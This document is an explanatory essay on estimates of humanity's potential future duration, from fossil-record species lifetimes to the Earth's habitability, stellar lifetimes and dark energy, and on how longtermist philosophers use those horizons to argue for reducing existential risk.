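# How long humanity's potential future could last

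## The horizons in The Precipice and where they come from

Estimates of how long humanity could survive range from about a million years to trillions of years or more. The low estimates are based on the fossil record of other species, and the higher ones are based on the future of the Earth and the stars. Philosophers use these estimates to judge how much the world would lose if humanity ended early. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives a well-known set in *The Precipice* (2020), where he argues that safeguarding humanity's future is the defining challenge of our time.

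Ord starts with the fossil record, which shows that mammal species typically survive for around one million years and that *Homo erectus*, a close relative of ours, survived for almost two million. He then considers how long the Earth will stay habitable, which is roughly a billion years, though the book's introduction gives a more cautious figure of hundreds of millions. Ord thinks humanity could outlast the Earth, because he knows of no fundamental obstacle to reaching other stars, and some of the more than 100 billion stars in the Milky Way will last for trillions of years.

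In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast about *The Precipice*, Ord said that some stars in the galaxy will still be burning in about 10 trillion years, and that new stars will appear for millions of times as long as that. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill explain why in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a 2019 working paper, and thank Ord for the explanation. Conventional star formation will cease in about 1 to 100 trillion years. After that, collisions between brown dwarfs, objects too small to ignite on their own, will produce a small stream of new stars for at least a million times longer. At the longest of these timescales, the universe will therefore have very few shining stars.

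The table gives these horizons as multiples of humanity's age so far. Ord's book puts that age at 200,000 years. His later essay, *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, puts it at about 300,000, which cuts every multiple by a third. Fossils support both ages. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites anatomically modern remains from Ethiopia that are about 195,000 years old and a more recently discovered fossil from Morocco that is about 315,000 years old, though its skull shape may be more primitive.

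| Horizon | Years | Multiple of 200,000 years | Multiple of 300,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical mammal species | 1 million | 5 | 3.3 |
| *Homo erectus* | almost 2 million | almost 10 | almost 7 |
| Habitable Earth | roughly 1 billion | 5,000 | 3,300 |
| Stars still burning | about 10 trillion | 50 million | 33 million |
| New stars from collisions | 10 quintillion or more | 50 trillion | 33 trillion |

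The species lifetimes in the first two rows run from a species' origin to its end. The other figures count from today.

### Potential and expected duration

The horizons set by the Earth and the stars are potential durations, meaning how long humanity could last if no catastrophe ended it and only nature and achievable technology limited it. A forecast would instead need the expected duration, which is the average of the possible lengths of humanity's future, each weighted by its probability. The expected duration can be much shorter than the potential one. Greaves and MacAskill, for example, work with a 1 per cent chance that civilisation continues until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years. Even if humanity ended tomorrow in the other 99 per cent of cases, its expected duration would be 10 million years, which is a hundredth of the potential duration and ten times the lifetime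 of a typical mammal species.

Much of the gap between the two comes from existential risk, which Ord defines as the probability of an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's longterm potential, either through extinction or through a permanent and drastic loss of that potential. The second kind includes a worldwide collapse of civilisation with no recovery and a dystopia with no way out. A new dark age that people eventually left behind would not qualify, however terrible. A tyranny that lasted for a billion years would be an existential catastrophe even if it did not shorten humanity's future.

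"Humanity" here also includes more than *Homo sapiens*. Ord said in the podcast that our descendants will develop into something else unless people work hard to prevent it, and that he sometimes writes of "humanity or our rightful heirs", who might even be digital beings. He would not count an unrelated intelligent species that evolved after our extinction. Humanity in this sense could outlast *Homo sapiens*. This is one reason to be careful with the fossil comparison, which measures the lifetimes of single species.

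### The billion years in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*

The billion-year figure is much older than Ord's book. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, though he wrote that most people believe the reverse.

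Parfit's reason was the time that extinction would take away. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth, he wrote, "will remain inhabitable for at least another billion years". If that possible history were a day, what has happened so far would be a fraction of a second (about 0.4 seconds, taking 5,000 years out of a billion). He thought that people with very different values could accept the conclusion. Classical utilitarians would object to the vast reduction in the possible sum of happiness. Others, who see little value in the sum itself, would object that extinction would prevent the highest achievements in science, art and justice, most of which still lie ahead.

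Parfit's comparison depends on whether the survivors could rebuild. If they never could, a war that killed 99 per cent of people would itself be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, and most of the difference Parfit saw between that war and extinction would disappear.

Parfit may not have been the first to distinguish losing everyone from losing almost everyone. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves* (2020), Ord says the first person he knows of to do so was the journalist Jonathan Schell, whose *The Fate of the Earth* appeared shortly before Parfit's book. Ord is also a little less definite than Parfit about the billion years. Parfit gave the figure as a minimum, while Ord says "roughly" in *The Precipice* and gave a range of 500 million to a billion years for complex life in the podcast.

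### What the lifetimes of other species imply

Ord compares a million-year species lifetime to an eighty-year human life, which would make humanity, at 200,000 years old, a sixteen-year-old, old enough to get into serious trouble. In the podcast he added that humanity could have about 800,000 years left, or a million or more, if it does not destroy itself. These two figures rest on different assumptions. Subtracting humanity's age from a typical lifespan makes sense only if older species are closer to extinction than younger ones. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, *If a typical mammalian species survives for ~1 million years*, questioned this. The commenter guessed that a species' yearly chance of extinction does not rise or fall much in any predictable way, and that humanity should therefore expect about another million years.

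The fossil evidence supports the comment. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite analyses of many groups of organisms in which a constant risk of extinction fits the data well. If the yearly extinction rate is μ, the probability that a species survives beyond *t* years is e^(−μt) and its mean lifetime is 1/μ, so a mean of a million years implies a rate of one in a million. If a species has already lasted *s* years, its chance of lasting *t* more is e^(−μ(s+t)) divided by e^(−μs), which is again e^(−μt) and doesn't depend on *s*. A species aged 200,000 years therefore has an expected remaining lifetime of a million years, the same as a new one. Ord agrees in his later essay, where he writes that most species in our position could look forward to about 10,000 more centuries, although he now puts our age at 300,000 years.

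Greaves and MacAskill make the same kind of comparison but get a much smaller number, 200,000 more years. They start from a lifespan of 500,000 years for a mammal species instead of a million, citing Ceballos and colleagues from 2015, and then subtract 300,000 for humanity's age. If the extinction rate is constant, the subtraction is a mistake, and their lifespan figure would give humanity another 500,000 years.

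The shorter lifespan is harder to fault. It matches the background rate that *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses for vertebrates, two extinctions per century for every 10,000 species. Ten thousand species living through a century make a million species-years, so this rate is one extinction per 500,000 species-years. But it is near the top of the published range. For mammals, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report fossil estimates from 0.4 to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or mean lifetimes of 2.5 million down to about 560,000 years. One estimate from molecular data implies more than 40 million years, though other researchers have criticised the method. Our closest relatives died out sooner than most mammals. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. A million years is a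 reasonable round number for these lifespans, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

None of these averages comes near a billion years. At a constant extinction rate of one in a million per year, the chance of lasting another million years is 37 per cent. For ten million years it is about 1 in 22,000, and for a billion it is effectively zero. Ord regards the million years as more of a lower bound, and points to the horseshoe crab, which has existed for some 450 million years. The crab's survival shows that a species can last much longer than a million years, but it is weak evidence about our own prospects, because the longest survivor among a great many species will be an extreme case. Anyone who thinks humanity could realistically last a billion years needs some reason to believe that its extinction rate is, or could become, far lower than a typical mammal's.

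### What survival so far implies about natural risk

Part of the reason comes from how long humanity has already survived. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used that length of time to put a limit on the total risk of human extinction from natural causes. It reflects all natural hazards together, while adding up the risks from known ones, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, would miss any that nobody has identified.

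Their method uses the formula above. If the yearly rate is μ, the probability of surviving 200,000 years is e^(−200,000μ). A rate of 1 in 14,000 makes that probability about one in a million, so the authors treat higher rates as almost ruled out. A rate of 1 in 87,000 makes it one in ten, and they conclude with modest confidence that the true rate is lower. Counting the two million years or so for which the genus *Homo* has existed tightens this second bound to 1 in 870,000. Ord makes a simpler version of the argument: if natural risk were even 1 per cent per century, humanity would have had only about a one in 500 million chance of lasting 2,000 centuries.

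One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation. If a species takes a long time to develop science, then any species that studies its own past will find a long record of survival, even if the danger was high and it was merely lucky. The authors modelled this in several ways. If the step to scientific observation happens by chance at a constant rate, the bounds move by less than a factor of two, because a species that survived heavy risk would most likely have taken the step early and would see only a short past. If science instead needs a nearly fixed time of about 200,000 years, the bias is severe and survival up to now carries almost no information about the risk. The authors find such a fixed schedule implausible, and note that modern behaviour such as art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before it became widespread in Europe and western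 Asia.

They also checked the bounds against evidence that this bias should affect less. Mammal and hominin lifetimes are consistent with the bounds. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across strike about once every 6 million years, and even a generous count of mass extinctions gives one every 30 million years. Supervolcanoes are harder to reconcile with the bounds, since one estimate puts eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres at one every 17,000 years. But it is doubtful that most of these threaten extinction, since communities in South Africa thrived before and after the largest eruption of the past two million years, which took place 74,000 years ago.

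The result sets only an upper limit on risk. A yearly risk just under 1 in 870,000 would still mean an expected duration of less than a million years. The survival record is therefore compatible with the million-year horizon but cannot, on its own, establish a longer one. The bounds also cover only hazards that have stayed constant or declined. They exclude nuclear weapons, and they may not hold for natural hazards that modern conditions make worse, such as a disease spread by air travel.

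The rest of the argument depends on Ord's claim that humanity is not a typical species. Some of the differences are encouraging. People can protect themselves from outside destruction in ways no other species could, and Greaves and MacAskill give the example of detecting and deflecting asteroids. They add that humans have a hundred times the biomass of any large wild land animal that has ever lived, and are spread across very different environments. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list a large range, a large population and a varied diet among the traits that lower a species' extinction risk.

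The same technology also gives humanity the power to destroy itself, a risk that averages from the fossil record don't reflect. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give a rough illustration using the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk of extinction that year would have been more than four times their most conservative bound on natural risk. Ord estimates the existential risk from all sources this century at about one in six, while Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' bound puts the chance of natural extinction below one in 140 per century.

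## How long the Earth, the stars and the universe could support life

The shortest of Ord's astronomical horizons is the billion years or so that the Earth will remain habitable, which depends on the Sun. As the Sun fuses hydrogen into helium, its core becomes denser, which speeds up fusion and makes the Sun brighter. It will be about 9 per cent brighter in a billion years and 20 per cent brighter in two billion. In about 5 billion years it will swell into a red giant and probably swallow the Earth, but the Earth's surface will be too hot for life long before then.

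### How a brighter Sun could kill plants

Most estimates of how long the Earth will stay habitable are estimates of how long plants will last, because almost all complex life depends on plants for energy. Heat could kill plants, but they could also starve, because the weathering of rock removes the carbon dioxide they live on. This weathering is part of a cycle that Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026) describe in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*. Volcanoes release carbon dioxide into the air. Rainwater dissolves it and reacts with silicate rocks, and the products run off into the ocean, where sea creatures use them to build calcium carbonate shells. The shells fall to the seafloor, which eventually slides into the Earth's mantle, where heat and pressure free the carbon dioxide for volcanoes to release again.

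Rock weathers faster when it is warm. As the Sun brightens, weathering therefore removes more carbon dioxide from the air, which weakens the greenhouse effect and cools the planet. If weathering responds strongly to warming, the Earth will stay mild but plants will eventually have too little carbon dioxide to survive. If it responds weakly, plants will have enough carbon dioxide but will overheat.

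In 1982 James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield estimated that plants had only 100 million years left. They assumed that plants would die out once carbon dioxide fell from today's level of a little over 400 parts per million to 150, the accepted minimum for C3 photosynthesis, which most plants use. Ken Caldeira and James Kasting pointed out in 1992 that C4 plants, such as maize and sugar cane, use carbon dioxide more efficiently and can survive on 10 parts per million. They estimated that plants would starve of carbon dioxide in 900 million years. Even without starvation, heat would kill them in 1.5 billion years, when the average surface temperature passed 50 °C. Over the next three decades, most estimates of how long plants could survive fell between 500 million and 1.3 billion years.

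Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, thought both limits were too cautious. They lowered the minimum for C4 plants to 2.9 parts per million, which alone moved Caldeira and Kasting's date from 0.9 to 1.3 billion years away. They also raised the heat limit to 65 °C, citing a grass from geothermal ground that can stay healthy for weeks when kept at that temperature for ten hours a day, if its roots host a certain fungus that carries a certain virus.

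Graham and colleagues also changed how the model calculates weathering. In their equation, warming by ΔT degrees multiplies the weathering rate by e^(ΔT/Tₑ), where a larger Tₑ means a weaker response to heat. Caldeira and Kasting used a Tₑ of 13.7 degrees, so 10 degrees of warming would double the rate. Recent studies support a Tₑ of 30 to 40 degrees, and at 31 degrees the same warming adds only 38 per cent. Plants also affect the rate, because their roots add carbon dioxide to the soil and speed up weathering. As plants dwindle, weathering slows, and the carbon dioxide in the air falls more slowly or even rises for a while. With these changes, plants last 1.6 to 1.86 billion years and then die of heat. But the result is sensitive to the weathering values, and with the least favourable ones that Graham and colleagues tried, plants last only about 550 million years.

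All these studies used simple climate models, many of them related, which treat the Earth as a single point or divide it only by latitude. Haqq-Misra and Wolf used a three-dimensional model that represents clouds, ice and the movement of water, and found that the simpler models had probably overestimated the warming from a brighter Sun. They considered two extremes of weathering rather than simulating it: strong enough to hold the average temperature at 15 °C, and so weak that carbon dioxide stays at 400 parts per million.

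| Weathering response | What ends plant life | Billions of years from now |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Carbon dioxide below 10 parts per million | 1.35 |
| Strong | Carbon dioxide below 2.9 parts per million | 1.64 |
| Strong | Carbon dioxide below 1 part per million | 1.84 |
| Weak | Average temperature above 50 °C | 1.68 |
| Weak | Average temperature above 65 °C | 1.87 |

The limit of 1 part per million applies to cacti and similar plants, which recycle the carbon dioxide they breathe out, and to water plants that can use dissolved bicarbonate. Haqq-Misra and Wolf call this limit tentative because nobody has tested it in the laboratory. The estimate in the last row holds only if plants in general match one unusual grass. The estimates of 1.35 and 1.68 billion years, which use the traditional limits, are therefore better supported than the two longest.

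### Oceans, oxygen and people

The Earth might lose its oceans while it could otherwise still support plants. In a "moist greenhouse", water vapour rises high into the atmosphere, sunlight splits it, and the hydrogen escapes to space. In a "runaway greenhouse", evaporation and warming reinforce each other until the oceans are gone. Haqq-Misra and Wolf cite estimates that these processes will start between 1.1 billion years from now, in a three-dimensional model by Jérémy Leconte and colleagues, and 2.19 billion years from now, in an earlier version of their own model. If Leconte's date is right, the loss of the oceans would kill plants before any of the limits in the table. The longest estimates for plants and for oceans come from the same family of models, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is correct.

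The Earth might become too hot for people while it still had plants. In Haqq-Misra and Wolf's simulations with weak weathering, the average surface temperature rises from 15 °C today to 28 °C in a billion years, 36 °C in 1.5 billion and 75 °C in 2 billion. The 36 °C average, which includes the poles and the nights, is close to human body temperature.

Strong weathering would avoid the heat but leave little food. C3 plants, which include wheat and rice, now account for roughly three quarters of plant growth on land. In two representative runs by Graham and colleagues, they die out after 500 and 800 million years. The remaining C4 plants could still feed people for a time, but the biosphere would be much poorer.

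O'Malley-James, Greaves and colleagues (2012), in *Swansong Biospheres*, expect oxygen to fall to zero within a few million years of the end of land plants, as animals and the oxidation of old organic carbon in rocks use up what is left. Oxygen could become too thin for people even while a few cacti and water plants survive, because these would produce far less than today's forests. Large mammals would probably die first, because they need the most oxygen. Placental mammals, including humans, would also be especially vulnerable to heat, because their embryos are very sensitive to it. Microbes could last much longer, perhaps 2.8 billion years in high-latitude mountains and caves.

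Ord's range of 500 million to a billion years for complex life still looks reasonable for people, even though the newer estimates for plants are nearly twice as long. The range applies only if nobody interferes with the climate or the Sun.

### Engineering a longer future for the Earth

People might be able to keep the Earth habitable for longer, for example by putting sunshades in space or moving the Earth to a wider orbit. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, examines some of the most ambitious proposals. In one, a swarm of mirrors focuses sunlight on a small part of the Sun's surface until the material there escapes into space. This would remove 13 per cent of the Sun's mass over 5.1 billion years. A lighter Sun burns more slowly, and its weaker gravity would let the Earth drift outwards. In Harry's simulation, the Earth stays in the habitable zone,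 the range of distances at which a planet could have liquid water, for 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion.

However, the habitable zone is a lenient test of whether the Earth could support life. Harry expects the brightening Sun to kill all life on the Earth's surface in about a billion years, well before the Earth leaves the zone. By the time the mirrors had finished, the Sun would be 12 per cent dimmer and the Earth 15 per cent farther from it, so the Earth would get about a third less sunlight than today. Harry also doubts that anyone could maintain such a swarm for so long, because one collision could set off a cascade of others.

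The more extreme proposal is to block out the Sun and replace it. Fusion reactors floating in the atmospheres of the giant planets would burn helium and hydrogen, and lasers would beam the energy to the Earth as artificial sunlight. Harry calculates how long the fuel would last:

- 3.8 × 10²⁶ kg of fuel × 1.3 × 10¹⁴ joules per kg ≈ 4.9 × 10⁴⁰ joules
- 4.9 × 10⁴⁰ joules ÷ 5.4 × 10²⁴ joules of sunlight a year ≈ 9.1 × 10¹⁵ years

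That is 9.1 quadrillion years, assuming no energy is lost on the way. If only a tenth arrived, the fuel would last 910 trillion years. No one has built a reactor that runs on ordinary helium. The sunshade would be about 350,000 kilometres in radius, on a tether made from a form of carbon that nobody can produce in bulk. Harry notes that its failure would kill everything on Earth within hours. The Earth would also need other help, such as several tonnes of antimatter a year to keep its interior hot after about 1.45 billion years, when plate tectonics would otherwise stop.

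Harry assumes that engineers could keep all this working throughout, and adds that the civilisation would need an almost zero chance of destroying itself each year. The 9.1 quadrillion years is best read as an estimate of how long the fuel would last. Removing mass from the Sun relies on less exotic technology, but would still need an industry far beyond anything that exists. Whether either method should count towards humanity's potential duration depends on whether the technology is achievable, which nobody can currently tell.

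### How long stars will shine

Small stars last far longer than the Sun because they burn their fuel more slowly. *A Dying Universe* (Adams and Laughlin, 1997) gives a star's lifetime as roughly 10 billion years × M^(−α), where M is the star's mass as a fraction of the Sun's and α is between 3 and 4 for small stars. A star with a tenth of the Sun's mass would last about 10 trillion years if α is 3, and longer if α is higher.

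The smallest stars have about 8 per cent of the Sun's mass and begin with about a ten-thousandth of its brightness. Dividing their fuel by the rate at which they burn it suggests they should last 800 times as long as the Sun, or 8 trillion years. They also use more of their fuel, because stars with less than about a quarter of the Sun's mass mix throughout, which keeps bringing hydrogen from the outer layers to the centre. Most of the Sun's hydrogen never gets there. Small stars brighten about tenfold as they age, which offsets some of this advantage, but Adams and Laughlin calculate that the smallest are still burning after 11 trillion years. This supports Ord's figure of about 10 trillion.

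At present rates, a typical disc galaxy would run out of gas for new stars in 5 to 15 billion years. But star formation slows as the gas runs low, and dying stars return some of their material, so Adams and Laughlin estimate that star formation will continue for 1 to 100 trillion years, the same range that Greaves and MacAskill give. Star formation could end earlier if gas stops forming stars below some critical density.

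The later stars, made by colliding brown dwarfs, would be very rare. Adams and Laughlin assume about 100 billion brown dwarfs in the galaxy, and estimate that each would go about 10²² years before a collision. That gives roughly one collision in the galaxy every 100 billion years. If every collision made a star that lasted 10 trillion years, only about a hundred stars would be shining at a time, in a galaxy that now has around 100 billion. Collisions would become even rarer after about 10¹⁹ years, as close encounters threw most of the dead stars out of the galaxy.

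The remaining energy sources are very weak. Dead stars called white dwarfs might stay slightly warm until about 10²⁵ years from now by capturing dark matter particles. Each would give off about a trillionth of the Sun's present power, less than 1 per cent of the sunlight that now falls on the Earth. If protons decay, as some theories predict, their decay would supply a little energy until about 10³⁷ years from now, and evaporating black holes could supply some until about 10¹⁰⁰ years from now. Adams and Laughlin deliberately left life out of their study, so these dates are not evidence that anyone could live on such sources.

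### What reaching other stars would require

Humanity could last for trillions of years only if people can reach other stars or build something like Harry's artificial Sun. Harry estimates that moving 10 billion people to another star at a tenth of the speed of light, with 1,000 tonnes of spacecraft per person, would take about 10³¹ joules for speeding up and slowing down. That is 10 billion years of humanity's current energy production. On the same assumptions, 1,000 colonists would need about 1,000 years of current production, an amount Harry projects humanity could produce in a single year by 2400.

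Supplying the energy for interstellar travel may be easier than keeping the travellers alive and settling them at their destination. The nearest stars are about four light-years away, so the journey would take at least 40 years, and crossing 1 per cent of the galaxy's diameter would take 10,000. The ship would need its own farms, artificial gravity and radiation shielding, and would have to recycle its water almost perfectly. Travellers might instead spend the journey in stasis, or machines might carry embryos and raise the children on arrival, but neither technology exists. The colonists would then have to make a planet habitable or live in space stations.

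Harry thinks moving to other stars is so difficult that staying on Earth would be easier. But most of the difficulties apply to moving a whole civilisation, and a few successful colonies could be enough to continue humanity's future. Harry's argument does not rule out small colonies, so it does not refute Ord's view that there is no fundamental obstacle. A colony near a star like the Sun would have to move again after 10 billion years at most. To last for trillions of years, people would have to live near small red stars.

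### Whether the universe will last that long

These horizons also assume that the universe will still exist, which depends on dark energy, whatever is making the expansion of the universe speed up. The standard theory treats dark energy as a constant property of empty space. If it is constant, the universe will expand forever and distant galaxies will disappear from view, but gravity will hold the Milky Way and its neighbours together. This would limit how many stars people could ever reach but have little effect on how long those stars burn.

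In March 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, produced evidence that dark energy might be changing. According to Space Daily's *We tend to think dark energy has always pushed the universe outward* (2026), dark energy seems to have begun weakening around 4.5 billion years ago. The best-known figure for the strength of the evidence is 4.2 sigma, below the 5 sigma physicists usually require to call a result a discovery. If dark energy were constant and the measurements had no hidden errors, a signal this strong would appear by chance about once in 37,000 tries.

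Hidden errors are the larger worry, because the signal appears only when researchers combine DESI's map with other data. Results reported in 2026 have not settled whether dark energy is changing. In August, Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) reported that a new result had shifted part of that evidence back towards constant dark energy. A month later, Lea's *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (2026) described a catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars that suggested dark energy may be changing. In November, Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reported that the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey also did not fit the standard theory exactly.

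Even if dark energy is weakening, the universe need not collapse. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) sets out three possibilities. Dark energy could regain its strength and eventually tear everything apart in a "Big Rip". It could fade almost to zero but stay positive, so the universe would neither rip nor collapse. Or its density could become negative, and the universe would then stop expanding and collapse in a "Big Crunch". Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls the crunch a remote possibility.

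*The Lifespan of our Universe* (Luu, Qiu and Tye, 2025) calculates when a crunch might happen. In its model, dark energy has two parts. One is a constant, as in the standard theory, but negative. The other is a field of extremely light particles called axions, whose energy is positive and falls as the universe expands. In the best fit, the axions' energy is +2.33 times the total energy in the universe today, and the constant's is −1.61 times. The sum is +0.72, so dark energy still speeds up the expansion for now. As the axions' energy falls, the negative constant outweighs it. Expansion stops about 11 billion years from now, when distances between galaxies are about 1.7 times what they are today, and the universe collapses about 9 billion years later, at an age of 33.3 billion years.

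The date is much less certain than the decimal suggests. Using the average of the values that fit the data, instead of the single best fit, the universe would end at an age of 40.3 billion years, or about 26 billion years from now. The data are also consistent with a constant of exactly zero, in which case the universe would expand forever. Luu and colleagues stress that their result depends on both the new measurements and their model being right. It shows that a collapse within tens of billions of years is compatible with current evidence but gives little reason to expect one.

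A collapse in 20 billion years would not affect the Earth's remaining billion years. There would also be time to carry out Harry's plan for a lighter Sun, or to settle around another Sun-like star for most of its life. But the collapse would rule out every future lasting trillions of years or more, including those based on the 10 trillion years of starlight and the 9.1 quadrillion years of fusion fuel. The longest possible future would be about 1/500 as long as the one Ord bases on the stars, but still 100,000 times as long as humanity has existed.

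## The case that a long future makes preventing extinction a priority

Even the shortest of these astronomical horizons, the Earth's billion years or so, would make extinction an enormous loss. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), puts a number on it. He takes the billion years from Parfit and supposes that the Earth could sustainably support at least a billion people throughout, about an eighth of today's population:

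- 10⁹ people × 10⁹ years = 10¹⁸ life-years
- 10¹⁸ life-years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

If the future could contain 10¹⁶ lives, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (a probability of 10⁻⁸) would be worth as much, on average, as saving 100 million lives. Bostrom concludes that people who want to help humanity as a whole should usually try to maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe. He offers this only as a rule of thumb, since other things also matter morally.

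Bostrom assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when the person lives or whether they already exist. He also counts all 10¹⁶ lives as lost to extinction, as if humanity would otherwise be certain to last the full billion years. The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised this step.

In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) suppose that humanity has only a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving for a billion years, with 10 billion people living in each century. A billion years is 10 million centuries, so the expected number of future people is 0.001 × 10⁷ × 10¹⁰, or 10¹⁴. The expected duration is a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts.

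A 2007 estimate found that a $20 billion asteroid deflection system could halve the chance of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. If the expected number of future lives is 10¹⁴, the system would save 50 million lives in expectation, at a cost of $400 each. The best programmes aimed at helping people now save about one life for every £2,500. The asteroid system looks several times cheaper, but it would lose that advantage if the expected population were a tenth as large, because each life would then cost $4,000 to save.

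Greaves and colleagues think such comparisons can create a duty, and that preventing extinction is in the same class as saving a drowning child. A person doesn't have to ruin their clothes to fetch a child's football from a pond, but does have to wade in if the child is drowning, because the child's life matters so much more than the clothes. The argument depends on the claim that preventing extinction would do many times more good than helping people now.

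### Where the largest numbers come from

Bostrom also gives two much larger figures, both meant as lower bounds. Biological people spread across the reachable universe could live 10³⁴ life-years, and human minds running on computers could live 10⁵⁴. He based both figures on times far shorter than trillions of years.

For biological people, he assumes that one planet for every thousand stars could support a billion people for a billion years. Each planet would therefore supply 10¹⁸ life-years, the same as the Earth, so the whole increase comes from the number of planets. Dividing 10³⁴ by 10¹⁸ gives 10¹⁶ planets, among about 10¹⁹ stars.

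For simulated minds, Bostrom uses an estimate that one star could power 10⁴² computer operations per second and assumes that a human brain performs 10¹⁷. Each star could then run 10²⁵ minds at once. He assumes that stars last 5 billion years on average and that no new ones form. Multiplying 10²⁵ minds by 5 × 10⁹ years and 10¹⁹ stars gives 5 × 10⁵³ life-years, close to his 10⁵⁴. The longer duration makes this figure only five times larger. Using every star instead of one in a thousand makes it a thousand times larger, and computing accounts for nearly all the rest of the increase. The computers would need nanotechnology that nobody has built. Stars that shine for trillions of years are so dim that they would add fewer life-years than one would expect from their lifetimes.

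Bostrom's figures describe how many people could live. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, tries to estimate the expected number of future lives and arrives at about 10³⁰. The table gives a rough estimate for each of Newberry's scenarios, assuming that scenario occurs.

| How far humanity spreads | Average duration | Biological lives | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 1 million years | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
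| Solar System | 2.5 billion years | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 2.5 trillion years | 10³⁵ | 10⁴⁵ |
| All reachable galaxies | trillions of years | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁵⁴ |

The Earth figure is a million years multiplied by 11 billion lives per century. For the Solar System, Newberry scales up the population to match the Sun's total energy output, which is about two billion times what reaches the Earth. The duration is roughly the midpoint between a million years and the Sun's remaining 5 billion. For digital lives, Newberry assumes that 1 per cent of the available energy runs minds that each need about 20 watts, as much as a human brain.

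Newberry combines the scenarios by weighting each by its probability, and argues that it would be overconfident to treat any of them as almost impossible. The total then depends mainly on small chances of settling space or creating digital people. A 1 in 100,000 chance of settling the Milky Way would by itself give an expected 10³⁰ biological lives, and a 1 in 1,000 chance would give 10³². No one knows these chances to within a factor of a thousand, so the 10³⁰ is little more than an illustration.

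Newberry also estimates how many future lives a sceptic should expect, but the arithmetic seems to be wrong. The sceptic gives the Solar System scenario a 1 in 10,000 chance, rules out anything beyond it, and expects almost no resources to go to digital people. Newberry reports 10²⁸ expected lives, but a 1 in 10,000 chance of 10²⁷ lives gives 10²³, and digital people would add only about a thousandth to that. Newberry describes the report as a working draft that probably contains errors.

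The Earth-only figure of 10¹⁴ is easier to defend. Newberry argues that human-made dangers could at worst reduce the million years it assumes to zero, while lasting safety could extend them to hundreds of millions, so the average is more likely to be too low than too high. The argument works if there is even a small chance of lasting safety, since a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving for a billion years alone gives an average of a million years.

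### Ord's framework

All these totals multiply years by people, and philosophers disagree about how much better it is to have more people alive at once. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord separates duration from value per year. He plots humanity's value over time as a curve, and the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. This area equals v̄ × τ, where v̄ is the average value per year and τ is the duration in years. If v₀ is the value per year today, the future is worth (v̄ ÷ v₀) × (τ ÷ 100) times as much as the next century.

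Ord thinks either factor could be a billion or more. But he considers the case for longtermism most robust when it relies on duration alone, because people are more likely to accept that extra time adds value to a good future than that a larger population at any one time does. If humanity lasted another billion years without life improving or the population growing, its future would still be worth 10 million times as much as the next century.

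The framework applies only if people can at least roughly measure value and add it up, and if each part of that value belongs to a particular time. Ord also gives later value the same weight as earlier value. These assumptions are compatible with the view that extra people add less and less value to a given generation, but not with caring about the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, because the value of one century would then depend on who lived in the others. The framework also leaves out parts of morality that are not about value, such as unbreakable rules.

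Ord uses it to compare ways of improving the future. In the table, v₁ is the value per year at humanity's end, and the first two rows assume that the date of that end stays the same.

| Change | What happens | Value added | Grows with duration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement | All progress comes *d* years earlier | (v₁ − v₀) × *d* | No |
| Speed-up | Progress becomes *g* times as fast for good | (v₁ − v̄) × (1 − 1/*g*) × τ | Yes |
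| Gain | Value per year rises for good by an amount *a* | *a* × τ | Yes |
| Enhancement | Value per year rises for good by a proportion *e* | *e* × v̄ × τ | Yes |
| Less existential risk | The chance of surviving near-term dangers rises by a proportion *p* | *p* × v̄ × τ | Yes |

An advancement of one year removes a year at today's level and adds a year at the final level. The benefit is the difference between those two years, however long humanity lasts. If progress brings about humanity's end, for example through a dangerous technology, the end also comes a year sooner, so humanity loses a year with no year added at the end. A speed-up would also make the future worse in that case, as long as the future is good overall.

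Reducing risk multiplies the expected value of everything that comes afterwards. If the chance of surviving near-term dangers rises from 80 to 81 per cent, the proportional increase, *p*, is 1/80, and the expected value of the future rises by 1.25 per cent. An enhancement of the same proportion would do as much good, but enhancements are hard to find because most improvements would have happened eventually anyway. If one scientist does not make a discovery, another usually will. Ord thinks the best candidates are improvements to humanity's values shortly before those values become permanent. Extinction would clearly be permanent, since nobody would be left to reverse it.

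### Safety against speed

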